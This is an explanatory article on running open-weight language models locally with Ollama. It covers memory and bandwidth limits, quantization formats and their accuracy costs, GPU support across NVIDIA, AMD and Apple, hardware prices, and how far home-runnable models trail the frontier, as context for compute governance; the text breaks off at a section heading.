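# Ollama on consumer hardware: Apple, NVIDIA and AMD support, and what it means for compute governance

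## Ollama and how a large model fits into a home computer

Ollama is a free program that downloads open-weight language models and runs them on the user's own computer. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Ollama's two founders previously built Kitematic, which grew into Docker Desktop, a tool that programmers use to run packaged software. In Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026), they recall that powerful open models were already free to download when they began, "but it was hard to get them working". They say 8.9 million developers now use Ollama.

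Ollama matters to compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the computing power it needs. Two of the main ideas in compute governance are legal duties that apply above a set amount of training compute and controls on the sale of advanced chips. Both assume that capable AI needs scarce, expensive hardware. Training a large model does, but running one takes far less, and a reader can work out how much less with simple arithmetic about memory.

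When a user types `ollama run` followed by a model's name, Ollama downloads the model, loads it into memory and opens a chat. It also starts a server, by default on port 11434 according to Ollama, so that a text editor or coding agent on the same machine can send prompts to the model much as it would to a commercial service.

Ollama relies on other people's software for most of the arithmetic. According to Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026), version 0.30, released in June 2026, runs models in the GGUF file format through llama.cpp, the open-source inference engine that Georgi Gerganov began. On Apple chips, Ollama can also use MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework. Ollama itself provides the catalogue, the download, workable default settings and the server. Even these are no longer unique to it, since llama.cpp now has its own one-line installer and server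 command.

### Training, inference and two limits

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it uses to turn the tokens so far into a prediction of the next. During training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens in batches and slightly adjusts every weight after each batch to improve the predictions. Inference is running the trained model to get output.

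Computer scientists count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. During inference, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes another 4. Training a model of 32 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the same model takes 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, about 45 billion times less. A good gaming card can do that much arithmetic in about a second, but holding the model in memory and reading it fast enough is harder.

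The first limit is memory:

bytes needed = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB, twice the memory of NVIDIA's largest gaming card, the RTX 5090. At 4.85 bits per weight, typical of a popular compressed format, it needs about 19 GB and fits easily. Actual file sizes are consistent with this calculation. The developers' table in llama.cpp's *quantize* lists Meta's Llama 3.1 in that format at 4.9 GB for the 8-billion-parameter version, 43.1 GB for 70 billion and 249.1 GB for 405 billion.

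The KV cache comes on top of the weights. For every token in a conversation the model computes a "key" and a "value" in each of its layers, lists of numbers that later tokens consult when they look back at the earlier text. Keeping these lists saves computing them again, but they take up room. AWS's *KV Cache Quantization* gives the size per token as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

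where the heads are parallel copies of the looking-back mechanism and the head dimension is the length of each list. Take a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value. Each token costs 262,144 bytes, about a quarter of a megabyte. At the default context of 4,096 tokens that Ollama documents, the cache comes to 1.1 GB. At 131,072 tokens, enough for a long book, it comes to 34 GB and outweighs the compressed model.

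Some newer designs need less memory for the cache. According to Atomic Chat's *gemma 4 26B A4B it GGUF*, a download page for one of Google's models, some of that model's layers use only the last 1,024 tokens, so their share of the cache stops growing after that point.

The second limit is speed. A model answers in two phases. In prefill it reads the prompt, many tokens at once. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each new token the processor must read the weights from memory all over again. Hence:

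tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, put the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth at up to 1.8 terabytes per second. Divide that by 19.4 GB and the ceiling is 93 tokens per second; add a gigabyte of cache to the reading and it is 88. So the 32-billion-parameter model cannot write faster than about 90 tokens per second on that card for a single user, however quick the card's arithmetic. (A server answering many users can do better in total, since one reading of the weights then serves all of them.)

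In timings of Llama 3.1 8B by llama.cpp's developers, shrinking the file from 16.1 GB to 4.9 GB, a factor of 3.3, raised decode speed from 29 to 72 tokens per second, a factor of 2.5. A further cut to 2.0 GB raised it only to 80 tokens per second, since unpacking the compressed weights and other fixed work also take time. Shrinking the file did not speed up prefill, which slipped from 923 to 822 tokens per second. During prefill, the processor reads each weight once for hundreds of tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed.

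Mixture-of-experts models benefit from the difference between the two limits. Such a model divides much of each layer into "experts", and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The Gemma model on Atomic Chat's page has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion per token. At 4.85 bits per parameter, the whole model takes 15.3 GB, but the processor reads only about 2.3 GB per token. This raises the theoretical ceiling on an RTX 5090 from 118 tokens per second to nearly 800. Actual speeds fall well short of that, for the reasons just given, but the gain is still large.

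The model still needs memory for all its experts, because the router chooses again for every token and may select any of them. Denneman, in *Understanding Unified Memory on DGX Spark Running NemoClaw and Nemotron*, used Ollama to load NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super on a desktop machine with about 121 GiB of usable memory. The model occupied 94 GB, and each additional 262,144-token conversation would have taken roughly 7 GB more. Denneman warns that if the operating system moves some of the weights to disk, inference stalls unpredictably, whenever the router selects those weights.

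The largest open models do not fit in a typical home computer's memory. Mistral Large 4, listed in Ollama's *Cloud models*, activates 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters, but storing all its weights at 4.85 bits per parameter would take more than 600 GB. Ollama offers the model through its own data-center service. Users run the same command, but their computers do none of the inference.

### Rounding the weights

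Quantization means storing a model's weights in fewer bits each, which loses some accuracy. The simplest version works on small blocks of neighboring weights. For example, a block might contain 0.70, −0.21, 0.12 and −0.46. Four bits can encode sixteen different values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The program finds the largest weight, 0.70, and picks a scale of 0.1 so that this weight becomes 7. It then divides every weight by the scale and rounds, which gives 7, −2, 1 and −5. It stores those four integers, along with one scale for the whole block.

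To use the weights, the engine multiplies back and gets 0.7, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.5, with errors of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Qwen's *llama.cpp* explains that only the stored weights are in low precision; the engine converts them back to higher precision before computing.

In practice, a block holds 32 weights. At 4 bits each they take 128 bits, and the 16-bit scale brings the total to 144, or 4.5 bits per weight. This is the older llama.cpp format Q4_0. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes it and its successors, and gives the standard approximation for the average squared error, Δ²/12, where Δ is the step between representable values. One extra bit halves the step and so cuts the squared error to a quarter.

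Blocks are kept small to limit the damage from outliers. Adding a single weight of 7.0 to the example would raise the scale to 1.0, and the other four weights would become 1, 0, 0 and 0, losing nearly all the information in the block. In a small block, an outlier affects only a few other weights, but each block needs its own scale, so smaller blocks take more space. The later formats make different tradeoffs between limiting this damage and saving space.

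Q4_K_M, the format behind the 19 GB figure, groups weights into super-blocks of 256. Each super-block contains eight groups of 32, and each group has its own scale and minimum, so the sixteen values a weight can take need not be centered on zero. The format stores these scales and minimums in 6 bits each, which keeps the total at 4.5 bits per weight. The "M" stands for a medium mixture, in which the tensors (the large tables of weights that make up a model) that rounding affects most get more bits than the rest. That raises the average to 4.89 bits on Llama 3.1 8B, according to llama.cpp's figures. Kurt quotes about 4.5 for the format, but the file Kurt measured was 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit original, which also works out to 4.89. Whoever makes the file can also run sample text through the model first to find out which weights matter most, which llama.cpp records in an "importance matrix",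 and then round those weights more carefully.

MXFP4 and NVFP4 replace the evenly spaced integers with 4-bit floating-point numbers. The four bits encode 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative, so the steps are fine near zero, where most weights lie, and coarser further out. In MXFP4, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, for 4.25 bits per weight. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* describes the company's own format, in which 16 weights share an 8-bit scale that can take values between powers of two. Each tensor also has one further scale, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight.

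For the four weights from before, NVFP4's finer scale cuts the average error to a third of MXFP4's, although one weight comes out slightly worse. The largest value available is 6, so the ideal scale is 0.70 ÷ 6, or about 0.117. MXFP4 has to use the nearest power of two, 0.125, and restores the weights as 0.75, −0.19, 0.125 and −0.5. NVFP4 can use 0.1172 and restores them as 0.703, −0.234, 0.117 and −0.469.

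### What the rounding costs

The most common metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text, with lower values being better. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight, averaged geometrically over the text, its perplexity is 8. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* cautions that the numbers are not directly comparable between models, so the relevant figure is how much compression raises a given model's perplexity.

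In June 2026 Ollama (2026) published such a comparison for Google's Gemma 4 12B, measuring Q4_K_M and NVFP4 against the 16-bit original. It reported that NVFP4, which it had just added for Apple chips, "roughly halves the quality loss" of Q4_K_M. Ollama was testing its own new feature on one model, and the result doesn't show whether the loss from Q4_K_M was large enough to matter.

Kurt's evaluation helps with that. Kurt took one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, made thirteen compressed versions with llama.cpp's own tool, and ran them all through the same tests: school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (HellaSwag), following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and resistance to popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA), as well as perplexity on Wikipedia text. A selection of the results:

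| Format | Reduction in size | GSM8K | MMLU | Mean of five tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 77.63 | 63.50 | 69.47 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 46.87% | 77.48 | 63.43 | 69.41 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 | 65.19% | 79.08 | 63.18 | 69.92 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 69.41% | 77.41 | 62.43 | 69.15 | 7.56 |
| Q4_0 | 71.03% | 75.66 | 62.20 | 67.98 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_M | 75.03% | 73.16 | 62.01 | 68.07 | 7.96 |
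| Q3_K_S | 77.23% | 68.31 | 59.31 | 65.49 | 8.96 |

Q4_K_M's mean score is a third of a point lower than the original's and its perplexity is 3% higher, but its file is less than a third the size. The 5-bit version scores higher than the original, which Kurt sensibly treats as noise. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a score near 77 has a standard error of over a point. Small differences in that column therefore mean little, but the drop at 3 bits is much too large to be noise.

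People with a fixed amount of memory usually have to choose between a compressed model and a smaller one. The 19 GB that hold 32 billion parameters at 4.85 bits would hold fewer than 10 billion at 16 bits. Losing a third of a point to compression is a small loss compared with giving up that many parameters. *Gemma 4 QAT vs non-QAT* (3h4x, 2026) likewise frames the choice as a search for the best model that a given card can run.

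Whether NVFP4 improves on good 4-bit integer formats is less settled than Ollama's chart suggests. Knoop and Holtmann tested the older Gemma 3 12B in 16 bits, in NVFP4 and in W4A16, a format that compresses the weights but leaves intermediate results at 16 bits. On GSM8K, the 16-bit version scored 82.5%, W4A16 82.0% and NVFP4 78.9%. Their NVFP4 version also rounded the intermediate results for speed, which may explain its lower score. A label such as "NVFP4" or "4-bit" is therefore only a partial guide to quality. localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* compared 53 compressed files of one model from four uploaders and found that some uploaders' files were consistently poorer choices for their size, except at 8 bits, where all four uploaders' files were the same.

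MXFP4's coarse scale measurably worsens a model's predictions. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B rises from 8.82 at 16 bits to 9.68 in NVFP4 and 11.49 in standard MXFP4. Better ways of choosing the scales lowered the MXFP4 figure to 9.88, so much of the increase came from the rounding method rather than from using 4 bits.

Small models seem to lose more accuracy than large ones when converted to 4-bit formats. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, converting to NVFP4 lowered MMLU scores by 2.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 4.1 points for Gemma 3 12B. The larger Llama 4 Maverick lost 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of that test, in the MXFP4 paper, and NVIDIA reports a loss of 1% or less on most tests of DeepSeek-R1, measured from an 8-bit starting point. The tests and procedures differ, so these results only suggest a pattern.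 If it holds, home users would see the larger losses, because they run small models.

With long contexts, users short of memory often compress the KV cache too. Ollama offers an 8-bit cache at half the original size, which it says usually has no noticeable effect on quality, and a 4-bit cache at a quarter of the size, where the loss in quality may be more noticeable at long contexts. localbench tested this on about 250,000 tokens in *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, measuring Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree exactly and grows as they differ more.

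The 8-bit cache did almost no harm to two Qwen 3.6 models, with a divergence below 0.04. The divergence was 0.108 for the dense Gemma 4 31B and 0.377 for the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 26B. With the 4-bit cache, the 26B model's most likely next token matched the original's only 68% of the time. Qwen's losses were concentrated in long documents, where the 4-bit divergence reached 0.581. Kurt's tests would not have detected any of these effects because they use short prompts and a full-precision cache.

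Model makers can reduce the loss from quantization through quantization-aware training. The developer rounds the weights whenever the model makes a prediction, but applies the corrections to a precise copy of them, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Google's Gemma 4 is available in a version trained this way. 3h4x warns that an often-quoted improvement of 54% is relative to flat rounding, which treats every tensor the same way, and that a mixed format like Q4_K_M is much harder to improve on.

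NVIDIA goes further with a recipe for doing the initial training in NVFP4. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model for machines with 16 GB of memory, only in MXFP4. Knoop and Holtmann had to leave it out of their quality tests, partly because there is no 16-bit original to compare it with.

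## How Ollama uses Apple, NVIDIA and AMD processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) do a language model's arithmetic much faster than a computer's main processor, the CPU. GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple do not run each other's code, and each maker supplies its own programming layer: CUDA for NVIDIA, ROCm for AMD and Metal for Apple. An inference engine therefore needs a separate backend, the software that carries out the model's arithmetic, for each maker's chips. Ollama chooses the backend for the user and then determines how much of the model to put on the GPU.

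### Placing a model in memory

When a user starts a model, Ollama looks for usable GPUs and checks how much free memory their drivers report. It compares that with the memory the model needs for its weights, its KV cache and some working space. If everything fits, Ollama loads the whole model onto the GPU. Otherwise it puts as many of the model's layers there as it can and leaves the rest in main memory, where the CPU runs them. If Ollama finds no usable GPU, the CPU runs the whole model.

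Even a small remainder on the CPU slows the model badly, because main memory is slow. Bandwidth is the width of the connection to memory times the number of transfers per second. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* gives that card a 512-bit connection, or 64 bytes at a time, and at 28 billion transfers per second this makes 1.8 terabytes per second. A typical desktop reads its main memory 16 bytes at a time, 5.6 billion times per second, which makes only 90 gigabytes per second. During decode each token passes through the layers in order, so the two reading times add up:

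time per token ≈ bytes on GPU ÷ GPU bandwidth + bytes in main memory ÷ main-memory bandwidth

A 20 GB model that fits entirely in the RTX 5090's memory takes about 11 milliseconds per token, or 90 tokens per second. If a tenth of the model is in main memory instead, the card takes 10 milliseconds per token and the CPU takes another 22, so the speed drops to 31 tokens per second.

Ollama's scheduler, which decides how much of a model goes on the graphics card, used to estimate the memory the model would need. An estimate that was too high left part of the card's memory unused, and one that was too low could crash the model. Ollama's *New model scheduling* (September 2025) announced a version that measures the exact requirement before the model runs. In Ollama's own test, which ran Google's Gemma 3 12B on an RTX 4090 with a context of 128,000 tokens, the old scheduler put 48 of 49 layers on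 the card and the new one put all 49 there. This raised decode speed from 52 to 85 tokens per second, cutting the time per token from 19.2 to 11.7 milliseconds. The one layer left off the card had therefore been taking about as long as thirty of the others.

A second test used two RTX 4090s and a prompt containing an image. Prompt processing speed rose from 128 to 1,380 tokens per second once the model's last layer and the part that handles images were also loaded onto the GPUs.

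To demonstrate its new scheduler, Ollama picked cases in which the old version had left just one layer off the GPU. *Memory allocation and model scheduling in Ollama new version*, an independent test of version 0.12.1, tried four models clearly too big for a 16 GB card and concluded that the new scheduler was worse. The CPU's share rose from 41% to 44% for Mistral Small 3.2, from 30% to 32% for Qwen3 32B and from 28% to 29% for Gemma 3 27B. It stayed at 21% for Qwen3 30B.

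These differences are small, and the test did not record speeds. Two of the three models that appeared to do worse also used more of the card's memory (Gemma 3 27B went from 13,771 to 14,817 MiB), so the apparent decline may partly reflect a change in how the new version counts memory. Even so, the test did not show the promised improvement. Exact measurement helps most when a model nearly fits on the card, since one that exceeds the card's memory by several gigabytes will be slow under either scheduler.

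Both tests also predate version 0.30, in which llama.cpp took over running GGUF models, so placement today may differ from either result. The command `ollama ps` shows how a running model is split between CPU and GPU.

### NVIDIA

NVIDIA cards have been the easiest to use with Ollama. NVIDIA gives each generation of its GPUs a "compute capability", a version number for the features that CUDA programs can use, and Ollama supports 5.0 and above. The table in Ollama's *Hardware support* lists cards from the GTX 750 Ti, a budget gaming card from 2014, to the RTX 5090 and the H100 and H200 data-center chips. According to Ollama's current hardware page, the cards need driver version 550 or newer, or 570 for the oldest generations.

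Some cards in the table have too little memory to be of much use. The GTX 750 Ti usually came with 2 GB, which holds at most 3.3 billion parameters at 4.85 bits per weight, with no room left for the KV cache. Ollama can use the card only for very small models or for a few layers of a larger one.

Cards of the same generation also differ a lot in speed. Knoop and Holtmann measured 3.5 to 4.6 times as much throughput on the RTX 5090 as on the RTX 5060 Ti, a cheaper card with 16 GB of memory. They used vLLM, an engine built for serving many requests at once, so the ratio may not hold for one person chatting through Ollama.

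Software has added smaller gains on the same hardware. Ollama says version 0.30 is up to 20% faster on NVIDIA cards, and credits optimizations by the NVIDIA and llama.cpp teams. That is a best-case figure from a test of one model, Gemma 4 26B, on one card, an RTX 5090. On Linux, a bug in NVIDIA's driver sometimes prevents Ollama from finding the card after the computer wakes from sleep. Ollama then runs on the slower CPU until the user reloads the driver.

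### AMD

On Windows and Linux, Ollama at first supported only NVIDIA cards. It added preview support for AMD cards on March 14, 2024 (Plushcap, *March 2024 Summaries*, 2024). According to AlternativeTo's *Ollama extends support to AMD graphics cards*, this release was version 0.1.29 and used ROCm to run on AMD cards.

ROCm has never covered all of AMD's cards. Its libraries contain machine code compiled in advance for particular chip designs, each with a code name such as gfx1030. If the libraries have no code for a card's design, they fail, even though the card could do the arithmetic. NVIDIA users have this problem less often, because CUDA programs can include an intermediate code that the driver translates for their card. AMD's *System requirements (Linux)* (2026) lists only two groups of gaming cards as officially supported, the RX 9000 series and the upper part of the RX 7000 series.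 It warns that on unsupported cards the prebuilt libraries "will cause runtime errors". Ollama's own Linux list includes older cards, as far back as the RX 5500 XT, but omits some models.

The RX 6700 XT was one of the cards missing from the support list. In *Ollama with AMD* (2025), the owner of two gaming PCs reports that Ollama fell back to the CPU on the one with this card and ran at least ten times slower than on the other, which had an NVIDIA RTX 3070 Ti. Volunteers later published builds that worked with this card and even with the much older RX 590. The tenfold figure comes from an informal comparison of two whole computers, but it gives an idea of how much speed someone with adequate hardware could lose because a software list omitted their card.

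On Linux, some unlisted cards can run code written for a similar design. ROCm has no code for the RX 5400's design, gfx1034, but it does for the closely related gfx1030. Setting `HSA_OVERRIDE_GFX_VERSION` to 10.3.0 makes ROCm treat the card as a gfx1030. This works only if the two designs are similar enough, and Ollama's documentation presents it as something to experiment with. Even supported cards need a recent driver. According to Ollama's current documentation, this means ROCm 7 on Linux and a driver compatible with ROCm 7 on Windows.

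Ollama can also run models on GPUs through Vulkan instead of ROCm. Vulkan is a programming layer, developed mainly for games, that works on GPUs from different makers. Most Windows graphics drivers already include it. Ollama first offered Vulkan as an experimental option that users had to switch on, then turned it on by default in June 2026 with version 0.30. Many AMD and Intel GPUs that ROCm does not cover can now run models without extra installation.

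Vulkan still causes more problems than CUDA. On Linux, it reports a card's free memory only to programs with special permission. Without that permission, Ollama has to use approximate model sizes to decide where to place layers, although the 2025 scheduler was meant to end such estimates. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) shows that in November Ollama was still fixing failures to load models on GPUs that share the computer's main memory.

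### Apple

In a PC, the graphics card has its own memory, which is much faster than the main memory, so leaving even one layer of a model in main memory slows the model considerably. Apple's chips have one pool of unified memory that the CPU and the GPU both read at full speed. A Mac with 128 GB of memory can therefore use most of it for a model, leaving some for the operating system and other programs.

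The model's speed then depends on the chip. Apple (2026) announced in August that the entry-level M6 supports up to 32 GB of memory, with a bandwidth of 170 gigabytes per second. Apple (2026) offers the new Mac Studio, a desktop for professionals, with the M5 Max, which supports up to 128 GB at 614 gigabytes per second, or the M5 Ultra, which supports up to 512 GB at 1.2 terabytes per second.

Apple also added matrix multiplication units, called Neural Accelerators, to every GPU core of these chips to speed up prefill, which is limited by arithmetic. In Apple's own tests with LM Studio, a competitor of Ollama, the M5 Ultra processed prompts up to 4 times as fast as the M3 Ultra. The M5 Ultra's memory bandwidth is only 50% higher, so decode should gain much less.

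Ollama originally used Apple's GPUs only through llama.cpp's Metal backend. In March 2026 it previewed a second engine built on MLX, which also runs on Metal but is designed around unified memory. Ollama (2026) compared the two engines on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Prefill speed rose from 1,154 to 1,810 tokens per second with the MLX engine, and decode speed rose from 58 to 112.

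However, the run on the old engine used Q4_K_M and the run on the new one used NVFP4, so the gain is not due to MLX alone. NVFP4 files are smaller, at 4.5 bits per weight against roughly 4.9, but under the bandwidth rule this would speed up decode by only about 9%, whereas decode nearly doubled. Most of the gain probably came from the engine, or from weights that are quicker to unpack. Only a run with the same format on both engines could separate the two. Ollama quoted 1,851 and 134 tokens per second for the following version, 0.19, but that test used yet another format, a 4-bit integer one, so it doesn't separate them either.

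The preview also required a Mac with more than 32 GB of memory. At 4.5 bits each, the model's weights take just under 20 GB, but a coding agent with long prompts also needs a large cache, and the operating system and the user's other programs need memory. The requirement excluded every Mac with the entry-level chip, since even the newer M6 supports at most 32 GB.

In June, Ollama reported that it had made the MLX engine up to 20% faster, partly by fusing operations, so that the GPU does several steps before writing a result to memory instead of writing and rereading one after each step. Ollama also added snapshots, which save the model's state at points a conversation is likely to return to, such as just before each answer, so that the model processes only what comes after. This helps with coding agents, which send the whole conversation again each time they use a tool and may make the model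 read the same files dozens of times during one task. An ordinary cache avoids this rereading only while each request continues exactly where the last one ended.

Some new models now become available on Macs first. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, launched on Ollama in November 2026 for Apple chips only, with PC support to follow.

### What the hardware costs

The table compares one machine from each maker at the latest available US prices. AMD's is a small computer with the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip, also known as Strix Halo, and has unified memory like a Mac. AMD also makes graphics cards, which are more like NVIDIA's but have much less memory than this machine.

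| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 5090, card only | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | about $6,400 to $9,500 (September) | Too little memory for larger models |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 computer | 128 GB, shared | 256 GB/s | from $3,500 (November) | Low bandwidth |
| Apple Mac Studio with the top M5 Ultra | 96 to 512 GB, shared | 1.2 TB/s | $6,799 to $22,299 (October) | Price of the larger memory sizes |

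The compressed 32-billion-parameter model can generate at most 93 tokens per second on the NVIDIA card, 62 on the Mac and 13 on the AMD machine. Llama 3.1 70B, at 43 GB, does not fit on the NVIDIA card. It fits on the AMD machine but can generate at most 6 tokens per second there, about as fast as a person reads. Mixture-of-experts models suit such a machine far better. For example, Gemma 4 26B requires reading only about 2.3 GB per token, so it can generate up to about 110 tokens per second on the AMD machine.

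Measurements fit the bandwidth rule at least roughly. *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (Kampman, 2026) found that Apple's older M4 Max decoded faster than both Strix Halo and NVIDIA's GB10, but also that bandwidth "isn't everything".

The GB10 is NVIDIA's own chip with unified memory. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) surveyed the makers' US stores on November 28. It found a GB10 machine in stock at $7,901 and computers with NVIDIA's newer RTX Spark starting at $5,999.99. Buyers who need more than 128 GB can get an AMD machine with 192 GB, as TechSpot's *One of the first Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 PCs costs $7,399* (2026) reported in September. Its bandwidth is only 6.6% higher than the 128 GB model's, according to Notebookcheck.

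All of this hardware was much cheaper a year or two ago. Knoop and Holtmann put the RTX 5090 at $2,000 in January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* gives a median price of $4,299 in June and a lowest price of $5,199 at the start of September. Less than two weeks later, only third-party sellers had any, some with poor ratings, so the prices in the table are asking prices, which buyers may not have paid. According to Notebookcheck, the 128 GB version of the Framework Desktop, an AMD machine, went from $1,999 in February 2025 to $3,449 in July 2026.

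Prices have risen mainly because memory chips are in short supply. The Next Web reports that Asus and Gigabyte blamed the shortage when they raised their graphics card prices in January, and that both have since raised them again, on NVIDIA and AMD models. *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Khullar, 2026) also cites more expensive chip manufacturing at TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's processors. In *Navigating the volatile silicon market*, Patel (2026) of Framework says the company used up its stocks of cheaper memory and then passed its suppliers' price increases on to customers.

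Apple's larger memory configurations are expensive. Upgrading a Mac Studio from 96 to 512 GB costs $15,500, or about $37 per gigabyte, according to Miller (2026) in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. That is 3.9 times the 2025 price per gigabyte for the same upgrade, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The entry-level Mac mini, with 16 GB, costs $899, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple price hikes continue*.

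Higher memory prices make quantization more valuable. Compressing the 32-billion-parameter model saves 44.6 GB, worth about $1,660 at Apple's rate. A private buyer also gets less memory for the same money than in 2025, so hardware requirements have fallen since then because of changes in models and software, not cheaper machines.

### Who did which part

Ollama's developers created the catalogue, the default settings and the server. They also wrote the code that detects the hardware, chooses the backend, places the layers and saves the snapshots. For users who would never have compiled an inference engine or picked among dozens of files, this work may have mattered more than any gain in speed.

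Ollama's speed on NVIDIA and AMD hardware comes largely from developers outside the project. In its acknowledgments for version 0.30, Ollama credits the llama.cpp developers, and also NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm and Intel for tuning the underlying code for their own chips. Many improvements reach Ollama's users when its developers adopt a newer version of llama.cpp, as they did in two successive releases in November 2026. AMD's decisions about which cards ROCm would cover also limited Ollama's hardware support, though volunteers filled the gap for the RX 6700 XT.

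Ollama's developers do more of the work themselves on Apple chips, where they write the code that runs each new model on MLX, including some of the fused operations. MLX now also has a CUDA version, which NVIDIA engineers helped build, so it is no longer limited to Macs. Ollama's November release notes include a change to how that version loads on Linux.

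## What home computers can run, and how this bears on training-compute thresholds

### How far home models trail the frontier

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated how long it takes before a model that fits on one gaming card matches the best model anywhere. Its researchers first worked out what fits. They allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GiB for overhead, and concluded that an RTX 5090 can hold about 40 billion parameters. They then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models under that limit and another to the scores of the frontier models, the most capable of their day. The average distance in time between the two lines was 6 to 12 months, depending on the test:

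| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of many tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open-weight model from LG that fits on the card, scored 74% in July 2025.

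Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena figure is consistent with this, since it is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions. But home models were improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80.

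The 40-billion-parameter limit also assumes short conversations. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, could already average 20,000 tokens per answer in 2025. At that length the cache grows to 15 GiB, which by the same formula leaves room on the card for only about 25 billion parameters. A Mac with 128 GB of unified memory can hold far more, but the analysis covered only NVIDIA's gaming cards.

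The best home model can't be better than the best open-weight model of any size, and even the best open-weight models trail the frontier. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up if the closed model's lead is within statistical error. Requiring the open model to score higher raises the lag to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

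These figures probably also overstate how well open models perform. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't train for. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. The new tests are also harder, which may widen the gaps between models' scores, so training for public tests may not explain all of the change.

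Inkling 2 Mini, which the US company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, looks much stronger on some tests than on others. It has 26 billion parameters and takes up about 20 GB. Ollama's release notes, as reproduced by Releasebot, give it 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports that the model has to fix. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the company's researchers ran the model offline on a MacBook Pro during a flight, and it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives it an index score of 20, presumably on the same scale that gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. Two models of similar size, Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B, also score 20. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap closed model, scores 28 at 15 cents per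 task.

Part of the shortfall is in factual knowledge. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, which lets it reason more without needing more memory. But Thinking Machines found that the extra passes don't help it store more facts, a capacity that depends mostly on the total number of parameters. The model makes up for this by searching the web, which it can't do offline.

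The strongest open-weight models are still too large for nearly all home computers. Raschka, in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, places GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the same general size class as the first Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. At 4.85 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes 591 GB, more than the 512 GB of the largest Mac Studio. Rounding to about 3.6 bits would reduce it to 444 GB, which would fit, but Llama 3.1 8B lost nine points on school mathematics at that level, and the machine costs $22,299. The four-month lag therefore applies to models that people with a server can run. For home computers, the 2025 range of 6 to 12 months is a better guide, and the private tests suggest that the true lag is near the upper end of that range or beyond it.

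### What the thresholds count

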